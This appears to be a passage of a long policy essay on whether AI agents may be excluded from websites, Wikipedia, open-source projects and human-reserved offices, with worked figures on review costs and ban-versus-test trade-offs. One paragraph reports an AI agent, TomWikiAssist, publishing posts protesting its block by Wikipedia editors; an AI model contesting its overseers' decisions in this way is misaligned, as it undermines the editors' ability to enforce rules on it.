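The condition in the first row matters because the website owner's agent may not need to use the website. If that agent reads prices straight from the owner's database, a limit of a hundred page requests a minute will restrict only rival agents. A regulator would therefore have to compare how many purchases or searches each agent could complete.

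Amazon's treatment of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, resembles the last row. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 and said the assistant's access would breach the terms that customers had agreed to. It also said that Muse appeared to store customers' login details, according to CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. Storing passwords is a legitimate security concern, but Amazon could address it by offering outside agents limited access tokens. Amazon's own agent, Alexa for Shopping, can complete purchases. Its American users spend 50% more per order than other customers, according to Mint's *Amazon wants shoppers to use Alexa, not Meta's Muse*. However, people planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help.

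The reasoning in the WhatsApp case would be hard to apply to Amazon. The Commission would first have to show that Amazon was dominant in some market. It provisionally found this in 2020 for Amazon's marketplace services in Germany and France, but settled the case two years later without a final finding. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it didn't allow Perplexity's agents, so it could argue that it never gave outside agents access to its store and that the stricter test for a first refusal applies. Muse can shop at Walmart and Best Buy, which makes it hard to call Amazon indispensable. Perplexity or Meta might answer that Amazon had always let customers use any browser, and that an agent is only a more capable browser.

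American law would make their task even harder. The Supreme Court did rule in 1985 against a ski company that had also withdrawn from earlier cooperation, in that case by ending the joint pass it sold with its smaller rival in Aspen. But in 2004 the Court described that case as at or near the limit of what antitrust law forbids.

Most refusals will come from companies that aren't dominant, and some of these companies will have worse motives than Amazon's. An insurer that is slow to pay hospitals would benefit from keeping Tally off its website, and competition law would probably not stop it. If Tally runs on its maker's servers and the insurer sends a letter forbidding access, the maker might even be breaking the law under *Power Ventures*, despite the hospital's permission. The hospital's best protection is to negotiate access for its software in its contract with the insurer before any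 bills go unpaid.

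## How do shared projects decide whether AI agents may take part?

Amazon can set the terms for its own shop, whereas Wikipedia and many open-source software projects depend on volunteers, who mostly write their own rules about who may contribute. Open-source projects publish code that anyone may reuse and offer to improve. Both kinds of project most need to protect the time of the people who check contributions, because an AI agent can produce work much faster than a volunteer can review it.

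### Ostrom's principles as rules for software agents

People who share a pasture can ruin it, because each herder gains from adding another animal while everyone bears the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and elsewhere that had avoided this without privatising the resource or handing it to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features of arrangements that lasted. These include clear boundaries on who may use the resource, a say in the rules for the people they affect, monitoring, penalties that rise with repeated offences, and cheap ways to settle disputes.

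In 2012 Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of Ostrom's eight principles into logical rules for software agents that share a resource. When an agent applies to join, the gatekeeper either admits it only if it meets stated conditions, such as a limit on past violations, or uses its own discretion, depending on the institution. The gatekeeper is permitted to expel a member only if the member's penalties have reached a set level, and expulsion may also require a vote. The paper's examples of entry conditions concern past conduct, but the same logic would work with a condition such as "is human".

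The researchers then simulated 100 members and 20 outsiders drawing on a pool that refilled at varying rates. They ran each set of rules 100 times, for up to 500 rounds.

| Members' behaviour | Rules in force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All obey | Boundaries only | Every pool ran out after about 140 rounds |
| All obey | Boundaries and a method of sharing | A fifth lasted more than twice as long |
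| All obey | The same, with members voting on the method | Every pool survived |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | The same three rules | Four-fifths ran out before round 140, the rest soon after round 300 |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Monitoring added, with expulsion for a first offence | Few ran out, but more than half the members were gone |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Rising penalties added | None ran out, and many more members stayed |
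| Half cheat, some make mistakes | Appeals added | Very few ran out, and even more members stayed |

A clear boundary did little by itself, and expelling members for one offence removed many who had only made a mistake. Each monitoring check used up some of the resource, so when all the members were honest, frequent checks emptied every pool before round 150.

The result on voting is weaker than it looks because members voted every round, while the outside authority used the same reasoning but reconsidered only every 50 rounds. Members did better because they reconsidered more often, and the simulation doesn't show that they understood the resource any better. It also assumed a monitor that never made a mistake, which no volunteer project has.

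### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia have long used programs called bots for repetitive edits such as repairing links. Wikipedia's bot policy requires bots to be harmless, useful and approved, and to run from separate accounts under a responsible operator. A group of experienced editors, the Bot Approvals Group, handles requests for approval.

1. The operator files a public request that describes the task, how often the bot will edit and how closely a person will supervise it.
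2. Other editors comment on whether the task is wanted and what could go wrong.
3. A member of the group authorises a trial, often of a few dozen edits, and editors inspect the results.
4. If the trial goes well, the group approves the bot for that task. A substantially different task needs a new request.
5. The operator has to answer complaints and repair damage. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions or exceeds its approval.

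The trial is weak evidence by itself. Fifty edits without an error exclude only error rates above about 6%, by the 3/n rule. Wikipedia can accept this because it keeps every earlier version of a page, which makes bad edits easy to reverse, and because a block takes effect immediately.

Wikipedia can apply its bot rules without proving that a program made an edit. According to policy text quoted on Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page, people who edit with semi-automated tools are more likely to be treated as bots if they work faster, make more edits or supervise the tools less. Creating pages on a large scale with such tools also requires approval.

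The rule on text from language models is stricter, and it depends on where the text came from. In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, Wikipedia barred such text from new and existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The earlier guideline prohibited only generating whole new articles. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content. There is also an exception for translation.

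Editors applied both sets of rules to TomWikiAssist, an account run by an AI agent. They blocked it indefinitely as an unapproved bot after its entries appeared to be machine-written, according to Particle News' *wikipedia blocks ai agent as editors enforce new ban*. The agent then published posts protesting the block, though its operator, technology executive Bryan Jacobs, said he might have suggested that it write about the episode. An agent like this could apply for approval to repair links, but under the current guideline it could not get approval to write articles, however accurate it was.

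### Open-source projects that ban AI and those that allow it

People usually propose changes to an open-source program by submitting a pull request, which a maintainer reviews before merging it into the code. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found rules on AI in 245 of them. The study added 36 policies from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbid it. Almost half require contributors to disclose their use of AI.

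The Zig programming language has one of the strictest bans: "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned AI-generated code in April 2024 because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, according to Live in the Future. PocketBase, a database program, stopped accepting pull requests from outsiders and gave "recent LLM spam" as the reason. RedMonk, a software analysis firm, finds that most policies prioritize reviewers' workload and code quality over legal concerns.

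Mastodon, which makes software for social networks, accepts AI-assisted code but considers the human contributor "the sole party responsible". The Linux kernel requires an "Assisted-by" tag on such code. Devtake's *sqlite refuses agentic code qemu opens door* reports that only a person can certify that the kernel project may legally use the code, and that this person answers for any bugs. Scientific journals use similar reasoning when they refuse to list an AI system as an author. Devtake also reports that QEMU, which simulates computer hardware, now allows AI help in low-risk parts of its code.

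The 83.3% figure overstates how welcome AI agents are, because most of these projects permit AI as a person's tool. Two-thirds of the policies require a person to do things like understand, test and explain the code, and only three explicitly allow full automation. Rust-analyzer, a tool for programmers, permits AI but bars autonomous agents from opening pull requests. Its maintainers want "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI" because other software depends on its projects.

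Reviewers seem to share this view. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that they didn't reject a contribution merely because AI wrote it. They wanted a limited change, evidence that it worked, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Reviewers with many requests waiting may be less patient in practice than these survey answers suggest.

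### What a cheap contribution costs the reviewer

Suppose AI agents send a project 200 submissions, a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check each one, and 5% are usable. The review takes about 67 hours and produces 10 usable items, or 6 hours 40 minutes of work for each. If the volunteer could have written such an item in three hours, the project would have done better to ignore all 200. In general,

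review time per usable item = time per submission ÷ usable share

At 20 minutes per submission, the usable share must exceed about 11% before reviewing takes less time than three hours of writing.

For at least one project, it is realistic to assume that only 5% of reports are valid. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who reported security flaws. As AI-generated reports increased, the valid share fell from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, according to Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. At 20 minutes a report, finding each valid one would take between 6 hours 40 minutes and 10 hours, up from two hours. curl ended the payments in January 2026.

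Afroz and colleagues also examined more than 2 million pull requests and issues (such as bug reports) from 294 projects. They used earlier trends to estimate what would have happened in 2025 without the surge in AI contributions. Maintainers merged pull requests from one-time contributors at a rate 18.18% below that estimate. AI may not account for the whole fall, because anything else that changed in 2025, including a weak job market that encouraged people to pad their CVs, would also affect the comparison.

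Better AI models won't necessarily reduce the work of reviewing submissions. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026), in *AI Slop and the Software Commons*, report that by October 2026 curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, was seeing few invented flaws but many accurate reports, often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. Different people using the same AI tools reported the same bugs to the Linux security list. If a project received 2,000 submissions and half were usable, reviewing them all could take 667 hours, even at only 40 minutes per usable submission. A project may therefore have to limit contributions even when most of them are good.

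Baltes and colleagues recommend that maintainers use AI themselves for jobs whose results a person can check quickly, such as grouping duplicate reports. They warn that an AI reviewer may repeat the mistakes of the AI that wrote the code.

### Enforcing a ban when nobody can tell who wrote the code

A ban can stop agents that identify themselves and people who follow the rules. The llama.cpp project, which makes a program for running language models, tells any agent operating without human oversight to stop and remove the project from its list of targets. A ban is much less effective against someone who copies code from a chatbot without disclosing it. Devtake reports that an Nvidia engineer's AI-written patch got into Linux 6.15 before its origin was disclosed.

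A ban on AI-assisted work can keep out careful contributors while careless ones ignore it. Suppose 60 careful people and 40 careless ones each want to submit one piece of AI-assisted work, and half of the careful work is usable but only 5% of the careless work. Without a ban, the project gets 32 usable items from 100 submissions. If the careful people obey the ban and the careless ones ignore it, the project gets 2 from 40. Real contributors don't divide so neatly. A ban also lets maintainers close suspicious submissions without a long argument, though they will sometimes suspect the wrong person.

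Disclosure rules depend on honesty too. In a July 2026 debate among developers of GHC, a compiler for the Haskell language, Moritz (2026) argued that disclosure marks AI-assisted work as not fully acceptable if a project disapproves of such work even when the contributor meets every other requirement. Contributors would then have a reason to hide their use of AI. The project behind Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, tries to avoid this by promising not to penalize AI use and by rejecting pull requests if it suspects undisclosed use.

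Some bans make sense even though a project can't detect every breach. A project worried about copyright can make contributors certify that they wrote the code themselves, which gives it someone to hold responsible if the claim is false. Teaching is another good reason for a ban. Maintainers often spend more time on a beginner's patch than the patch is worth because the beginner may become a maintainer. In Afroz and colleagues' mailing-list archive, one mentor said that reviewing AI code felt like "free work for robots". Hora and colleagues found policy changes that barred AI only from easy tasks with instructions, which protects beginners' work without excluding AI from the rest of the project.

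### Evidence, quotas, deposits and reputation

Baltes and colleagues propose that projects require the same evidence from everyone, since nobody can verify how a contributor used AI. For example, a bug fix should come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. If checking for such evidence took two minutes per submission and removed 80% of the useless submissions and no good ones, 48 of the original 200 would remain for full review, and total review time would fall from 67 hours to about 23.

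LLVM, a project that makes tools for building compilers, has a proposed policy with a similar test. A maintainer can label a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it would take too much effort for its likely benefit, whether AI produced it or it needs a lot of revision. The maintainer then pastes in a standard reply and stops engaging.

| Rule | How a careless contributor could get round it | Who else it burdens |
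|---|---|---|
| Evidence with every submission | Generate tests that look convincing but check little | People with small, obvious fixes |
| A quota on open submissions | Use many accounts | Productive newcomers |
| A refundable deposit | Pay it, if the expected reward is large enough | People who can't easily risk the money |
| A record of accepted work | Build one with easy AI-generated fixes | All newcomers |

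Quotas limit the total workload, which matters most when the submissions are good. Kilo Code, an AI coding tool, generally allows three open pull requests per person, and in June 2026 GitHub began letting projects limit open pull requests from outsiders. Like limits on web requests, quotas work best if extra accounts are hard to create, because an operator with 67 accounts could send 200 submissions at once under a limit of three.

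A deposit makes the contributor bear some of the risk. If a project pays $500 for a valid security report and 5% of someone's reports are valid, they earn $25 per report on average. A deposit of about $27, which the project keeps if the report is invalid, would make those reports unprofitable. Someone who is right half the time would still expect to make more than $230 per report. The project should give forfeited deposits away, or it will profit from rejecting people. The right deposit is much harder to calculate when no money is on offer and contributors want a line on a CV.

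A project that requires contributors to have an established reputation loses few changes at first, but it suffers later if it has shut out future maintainers. Rahman and colleagues cite research on popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors were 49% of all contributors but made under 2% of the recorded changes. Reputation also doesn't guarantee that a contribution will be manageable. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) reports that a member of the technical committee of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, and more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. A size limit would have addressed that problem more directly.

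Penalties need some restraint because reviewers make mistakes. Ghostty, a terminal program, puts people who submit poor AI-generated work on a public list that other projects can use, so a wrongful accusation could also hurt someone in those projects. Baltes and colleagues propose returning incomplete work first, restricting repeat offenders later, and letting contributors ask a designated maintainer to reconsider. This resembles the combination of rising penalties and appeals that kept the most members in Pitt and colleagues' simulation.

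Letting agents help decide the rules would be riskier than letting them contribute. Every member in that simulation had a vote, but one operator could run enough copies of an agent to outvote the volunteers who do the reviewing. A project can avoid this by approving agents for particular tasks, as Wikipedia does with bots, and letting only people decide the rules.

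## Which offices and professional roles are reserved for humans?

Like Wikipedia, most professions and public bodies let AI systems do some tasks but reserve authority for people. An AI system may draft a judgment or prepare a prescription, but a human must hold the office and answer for the result. In most recent cases that tested this, the AI turned out to be an assistant or to have a grand title but no power. The closest thing to an exception is in medicine.

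### Authors of scientific papers

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules thousands of journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially to the work, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. Since 2023 the committee has told journals not to list chatbots as authors, because a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy or originality. The human authors are responsible for whatever the AI wrote. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, adds that an AI tool can't declare a conflict of interest or manage a licence agreement.

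An AI system might well meet the first two conditions. Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers led in October 2025, reversed the usual rule and required an AI system to be the first author of every paper. It used AI reviewers for the first round and accepted 48 of more than 250 submissions. The AI systems did much of the work, but people submitted the papers and could be co-authors, so a reader who found a false result still had to take it up with a human.

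### Inventors and copyright authors

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, named his AI system DABUS as the inventor of a food container and a flashing light in British patent applications. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the applications in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (Kitchin, 2023). According to the court's summary, an inventor must be a natural person, and anyone else who wants the patent must claim it through the inventor. Owning DABUS therefore didn't entitle Thaler to the patents, because he had no inventor to claim through. An American appeals court had reached the same conclusion about inventors in 2022.

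Gowling WLG's *Patent applications must identify human inventors* points out that the British rule excludes non-human legal persons, such as companies, as well as machines. A company can own a patent, but it can't be the inventor.

Thaler also tried to register the copyright in a picture, listing his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett read the Copyright Act as a whole to require a human author. Under the Act, an author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, the copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and the author's family can inherit certain rights. Machines don't own property, die or have heirs. Millett did not treat any one of these facts as decisive. In the nineteenth century, for example, married women wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law barred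 them from owning it.

The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal in March 2026. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, writes that this ends the dispute, at least for now.

Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the ruling will have little practical effect, because the person who used the AI can be the author instead. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, quotes Millett and the government's lawyers making a similar point. Someone who rewrites or rearranges what the AI produced can claim authorship this way. But the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't generally give a person enough control over the result, so someone who types one sentence and publishes the picture may have no copyright in it. The rule also depends on applicants being honest. Thaler lost because he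 declared that a machine had made the picture, and an applicant who didn't mention the machine would probably have got the registration.

### Company directors

Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. British law requires at least one director who is a natural person. Directors owe the company care and loyalty, and a court can make those who fail in these duties pay damages or ban them from running companies. These penalties would not deter a program, because it has no money or career to lose.

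Companies have still given AI systems board roles. In 2024 International Holding Company, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, made an AI system a board observer without a vote. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that its system, SKAI, would vote. If SKAI's vote decided a disastrous investment, the human directors would be the only board members anyone could sue.

### Judges and arbitrators

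Under official guidance, judges in England and Wales may use AI to summarise documents but are personally responsible for everything issued in their name. The EU AI Act's preamble similarly states that AI may support a judge's decision but not replace it. But a judge's signature doesn't guarantee that the judge has checked the text. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted with help from AI and that contained serious errors.

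Arbitration is private judging that both sides agree to, so they have more freedom over who decides. In autumn 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Despite its name, the system assists a human arbitrator. The AAA trained it on more than 1,500 earlier awards. It summarises each side's case, lets the parties correct the summary, and drafts an award, which the human arbitrator revises and issues. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* stresses that the award belongs to the human, who has to catch any mistakes.

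The parties don't see the draft award, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it unchanged. The AAA could publish how often its arbitrators change the draft's outcome. As of March 2026, however, the system had not yet issued an award, which Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes partly to the need for both sides' consent. The AAA planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute later that year, according to Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026).

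In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the law professor Amy Schmitz questions whether an award made without a human arbitrator could be enforced under American arbitration law, which doesn't clearly define arbitration. French law requires arbitrators in domestic cases to be natural persons.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's services website, would become a minister and rid public contracts of corruption. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes his reasoning that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals.

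Diella, Albania's AI minister, is a minister in title only. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's decree appointing the cabinet made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The Albanian Government's cabinet list mentions Diella only in Rama's entry. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had made any decisions.

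A program that can't take bribes offers little protection against corruption among the people who control it. In December 2025 a court ordered house arrest for the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, because prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, the people who write Diella's instructions have personal ties that could influence them.

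The defendants in a lawsuit give a better idea of who answers for Diella. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the government used, had agreed to represent a virtual assistant, not a minister. She is suing the cabinet, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million, DW reports. An administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella but let her case continue. Rama still told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Albania had created Diella partly to make the state more accountable (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)).

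### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In Utah, an AI system made by the start-up Doctronic has come close to doing part of a doctor's job alone. State and federal laws don't allow programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The system therefore has an exemption rather than a licence. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let an AI system count as a licensed practitioner if the state authorised it and federal regulators approved it.

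Doctronic's system asks the patient questions, checks their prescription history, and either renews the drug or passes the case to a doctor. The Becker's Hospital Review article *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the system covers 190 common drugs and costs $4 per renewal. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or prescribe controlled substances. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system handles that class by itself.

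TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's results for the pilot's first five months. At those rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests and refer the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors would agree with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and want more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. They would consider about 87 of the 280 referrals overcautious.

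These figures measure agreement, which is only indirect evidence of safety. The doctors based their reviews on information the system had gathered, so they could miss a symptom it never asked about. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar, gives the example of a patient at a renewal visit who mentions a headache or rash that might be a side effect. And 250 reviews are too few to find rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be about a 78% chance that the doctors saw none in their 250 reviews.

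Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after the state had agreed to it, and in April asked for it to be suspended. The state's AI office replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation. In July the board still wanted the trial stopped (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a doctor, but Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, finds the contract unclear about the company's responsibility if an error injures someone. The state should settle that before the doctors stop checking, because after that no individual professional will have approved a prescription renewal.

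### What personhood bans prevent

Two years before the trial, Utah passed a law forbidding public bodies from recognising an AI system as a legal person, meaning something that can own property, make contracts and sue or be sued in its own name. Idaho and North Dakota have similar laws. All three laws also deny personhood to animals and features of the natural environment. In these states, Tally, the bill-collecting agent, couldn't sue in its own name unless the legislature changed the law.

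But these laws don't restrict the work an AI system does for somebody else, as Utah's trial shows. They also don't clearly prevent software from running a company, because the company is the legal person. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, commit it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, which limits this method, but an owner who stays on and never interferes can achieve much the same result. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers.

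Supporters of these laws also want to stop companies from blaming their software, but courts can reject that excuse without a personhood ban. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed.

### Punishment, judgement and membership

People give three main reasons for reserving roles for humans: the holder must be someone who can be punished, the work needs judgement that machines lack, or the office gets its authority from being held by a member of the community. None of these fits patents and copyright well, because patent and copyright rules mostly determine who can acquire a property right.

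| Role | AI's position in the latest case | Main ground for requiring a human | Could better performance answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific author | First author at one experimental conference | Punishment | No, though a responsible co-author could |
| Inventor or copyright author | A person's tool | The law gives the right to people | No |
| Company director | Observer, or voter by announcement | Punishment | No |
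| Judge | Assistant | Judgement and membership | Only the first |
| Arbitrator | Assistant | Judgement | Largely |
| Minister | Title only | Membership | No |
| Clinician | One task, under a waiver | Judgement | Largely |

The need for someone to punish is a reason to make a person responsible for the work, but that person doesn't have to do all of it. Authors answer for their assistants' mistakes, and companies for their employees'. But the responsible person can become a scapegoat. An arbitrator who had to sign 50 AI-written awards a day could be punished for a bad one but could hardly have prevented it. Reserving a role for a human so that there is someone to punish protects the public only if that person has enough time and information to disagree with the AI's output.

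Tests can show whether machines lack the necessary judgement. Quinn Emanuel report the view that assessing a witness's credibility takes uniquely human judgement. But in a 2006 review of the research, Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths only about 54% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. If an AI system did clearly better in realistic trials, the objection that machines lack this judgement would lose most of its force. Anyone who relies on that objection should say in advance what result would change their mind.

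No test result would answer the argument from membership. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be liable to judgment themselves. A judge who sends someone to prison lives under the same criminal law and could one day be the defendant, but a program could not, however accurate its verdicts. Similarly, a pollster who could predict every election perfectly would have no right to cancel the vote and appoint the winner. Artan Fuga, an Albanian professor of communications, makes a related point in DW's report on Diella when he warns against placing "technical rationality above political accountability".

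This argument is strongest for jurors, criminal judges and ministers, because they have power over people who never agreed to it. It is weaker for arbitrators, whose authority comes from the parties' consent, and weaker still for clinicians, because most patients care much more about getting well than about whether their doctor is a fellow citizen.

One objection is that human judges often don't meet the standard either. A wealthy judge is unlikely to face eviction, and a citizen who rules on deportations can't be deported. This is a good reason to recruit judges from more varied backgrounds, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. The argument also assumes that an AI system can't be a member of the community, an assumption that depends on whether a difference in nature can justify unequal treatment.

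### Who pays for keeping machines out

The best argument against reserving a role for humans is that it harms people who can't get a human to fill it. A patient who has run out of blood-pressure pills and can't get a doctor's appointment for weeks may be choosing between a $4 AI renewal and no pills.

Reserving a role for humans harms more people if an AI system is also better at it. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from a medical journal. It could ask questions and order tests, as a doctor would. It correctly diagnosed 80% of the cases, compared with an average of 20% for experienced doctors, and its tests cost about 20% less. If that difference in accuracy held for real patients with similar illnesses, relying on the doctors alone would leave 60 more people in every 100 without a correct diagnosis.

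The AI system's lead over doctors probably wouldn't carry over in full to ordinary clinics. The doctors in the test had to work without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, and the cases were far more unusual than those in an ordinary clinic. Microsoft also developed the system it was testing. But the gap is large enough that defenders of the doctors' monopoly on diagnosis need evidence of their own.

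Patients could get much of this benefit even if the AI had no licence, because a doctor could use the same system. The AAA likewise claims savings of 35% to 45% from its AI Arbitrator, even though a human still issues every award, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026). If an ordinary arbitration cost a builder $10,000, one using the AI would cost $5,500 to $6,500, and a claim for $8,000 would become worth bringing. The savings estimate comes from the AAA's own early testing, so it may be optimistic.

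Whether to require a human also depends on the benefits and drawbacks of their involvement. In Utah, ending doctors' review of prescription renewals would give about 655 in every 1,000 patients a faster renewal that a doctor would have approved anyway. Another 65 would get a renewal without the further check that a doctor wanted. Ending the review is worthwhile if the average harm from a missed check is less than about ten times the average benefit of a faster renewal. That may be true of a mild allergy drug but not of one that can damage the liver, so the state should decide drug by drug, using evidence of patient outcomes as well as whether doctors agreed with the AI.

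A similar calculation can't settle who should decide criminal cases, although delay matters there too. A defendant who spends a year in jail waiting for a human judge is seriously harmed by the wait. Courts can shorten it by using AI to organise evidence and prepare drafts, provided that judges have time to read them. In civil disputes over money, courts could also offer an automatic decision if both parties agree to it, with a right to a fresh hearing before a judge. The parties' consent would give the decision some of the authority that a program lacks, but only if the human hearing was affordable and reasonably quick. Otherwise, people with little money would accept the program's decision because they couldn't afford to wait for a judge.

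## Is it unfair to exclude a system because of the kind of thing it is?

People who call it unfair to exclude a system because of its kind may mean that it is unfair to those who make or use the system. If an insurer's website bars all AI agents, the hospital that relies on Tally to collect its bills loses time and money, however well Tally behaves. They may also mean that the rule is unfair to Tally itself, which is possible only if Tally has interests, so that things can go better or worse for it.

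Ordinary definitions of discrimination cover only people. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy definition quoted on the podcast Elucidations covers disadvantages to "persons" because they belong to a salient social group.

### Pit bulls and generalisations

Frederick Schauer, who taught at Harvard, defended judging individuals by their kind in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his main examples is laws against owning pit bull terriers, which some dog owners called "canine racism". Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) cites a report that pit bulls were 1% of American dogs but caused 20 of the 28 recorded deaths from dog bites between 1983 and 1987.

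On those figures, a pit bull was about 250 times as likely to kill someone as another dog. But if America had 50 million dogs, its 500,000 pit bulls killed four people a year, or one for every 125,000 of them. The relative rate shows which breed to worry about. To decide on a ban, a town also needs the absolute rate, the number of serious injuries and some idea of what the dogs mean to their owners.

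Owners wanted towns to judge each dog by its behaviour rather than its breed. Schauer replies that this is generalising too, because a dog that attacks a doll in a test might never attack a child. A gatekeeper that refuses an AI agent for misbehaving in a simulation designed to tempt it is also predicting from a correlation. Behaviour is often a better predictor than kind, but that depends on the test.

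Schauer does not defend every generalisation. Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003) reports that he distinguishes generalisations based on traits that predict behaviour from spurious ones, such as the belief that Capricorns are self-confident. He also warns that people give too much weight to visible traits. Airport staff might watch a young Middle Eastern man and overlook a northern European just out of prison for an explosives offence. A model's country of origin is similarly easy to notice, while its developer's security practices take work to find out.

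He adds that a fixed rule can be fairer than the discretion of officials who can't be trusted. That is a good reason to publish admission criteria, but the criteria could still be about conduct.

### Comparing a ban with a test

Suppose 200 AI agents apply to use a payment network, 100 of kind A and 100 of kind B. Of these, 10 agents of kind A and 2 of kind B are unsafe. The network could exclude kind A, test every agent, or combine the two. Its test wrongly fails 10% of safe agents. A good version of the test catches 80% of unsafe agents, and a weak version catches 30%.

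| Rule | Unsafe agents stopped (of 12) | Safe agents refused (of 188) |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude kind A, admit all of kind B | 10 | 90 |
| Give everyone the good test | 9.6 | about 19 |
| Give everyone the weak test | 3.6 | about 19 |
| Exclude kind A, give kind B the good test | 11.6 | about 100 |

Excluding kind A stops 0.4 more unsafe agents than the good test does, on average, but refuses 71 more safe ones. This is worthwhile only if one unsafe agent does more than 178 times as much harm as a safe one does good. But then the network shouldn't admit kind B unchecked either, because refusing kind B would stop 2 unsafe agents and turn away 98 safe ones, which is worthwhile once the harm exceeds 49 times the benefit. A network with a good test therefore has no reason to ban kind A while admitting kind B unchecked.

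The network might have a reason to ban kind A and test kind B. Compared with testing everyone, this stops 2 more unsafe agents but refuses 81 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm of admitting an unsafe agent is more than about 40 times the benefit of admitting a safe one. The case for a simple ban is much stronger if the network has only the weak test. The ban then stops 6.4 more unsafe agents than testing everyone would, and it is the better choice once the harm exceeds about 11 times the benefit.

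Hinsch (2022) suggests using a fairness index to judge statistical profiles. A crude measure is the number of safe agents refused for each unsafe agent stopped. It is 9 for the ban on kind A, about 5 for the weak test and about 2 for the good test. But the weak test lets in more than eight unsafe agents, so fairness to applicants can't be the only consideration.

The network's operators also need to know that the kinds differ in risk. If they examined 20 agents of each kind and found two unsafe ones, both of kind A, that would be very poor evidence that kind A is riskier. Even if the kinds were equally risky, two unsafe agents would be of the same kind almost half the time.

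A narrower category may also work better. If the 10 unsafe agents all run on one flawed model, and 25 agents of kind A use that model, excluding those 25 stops all 10 unsafe agents and refuses only 15 safe ones. Unlike a test, a ban on kind A also gives developers no reason to make their agents safer, because the agents will be refused anyway.

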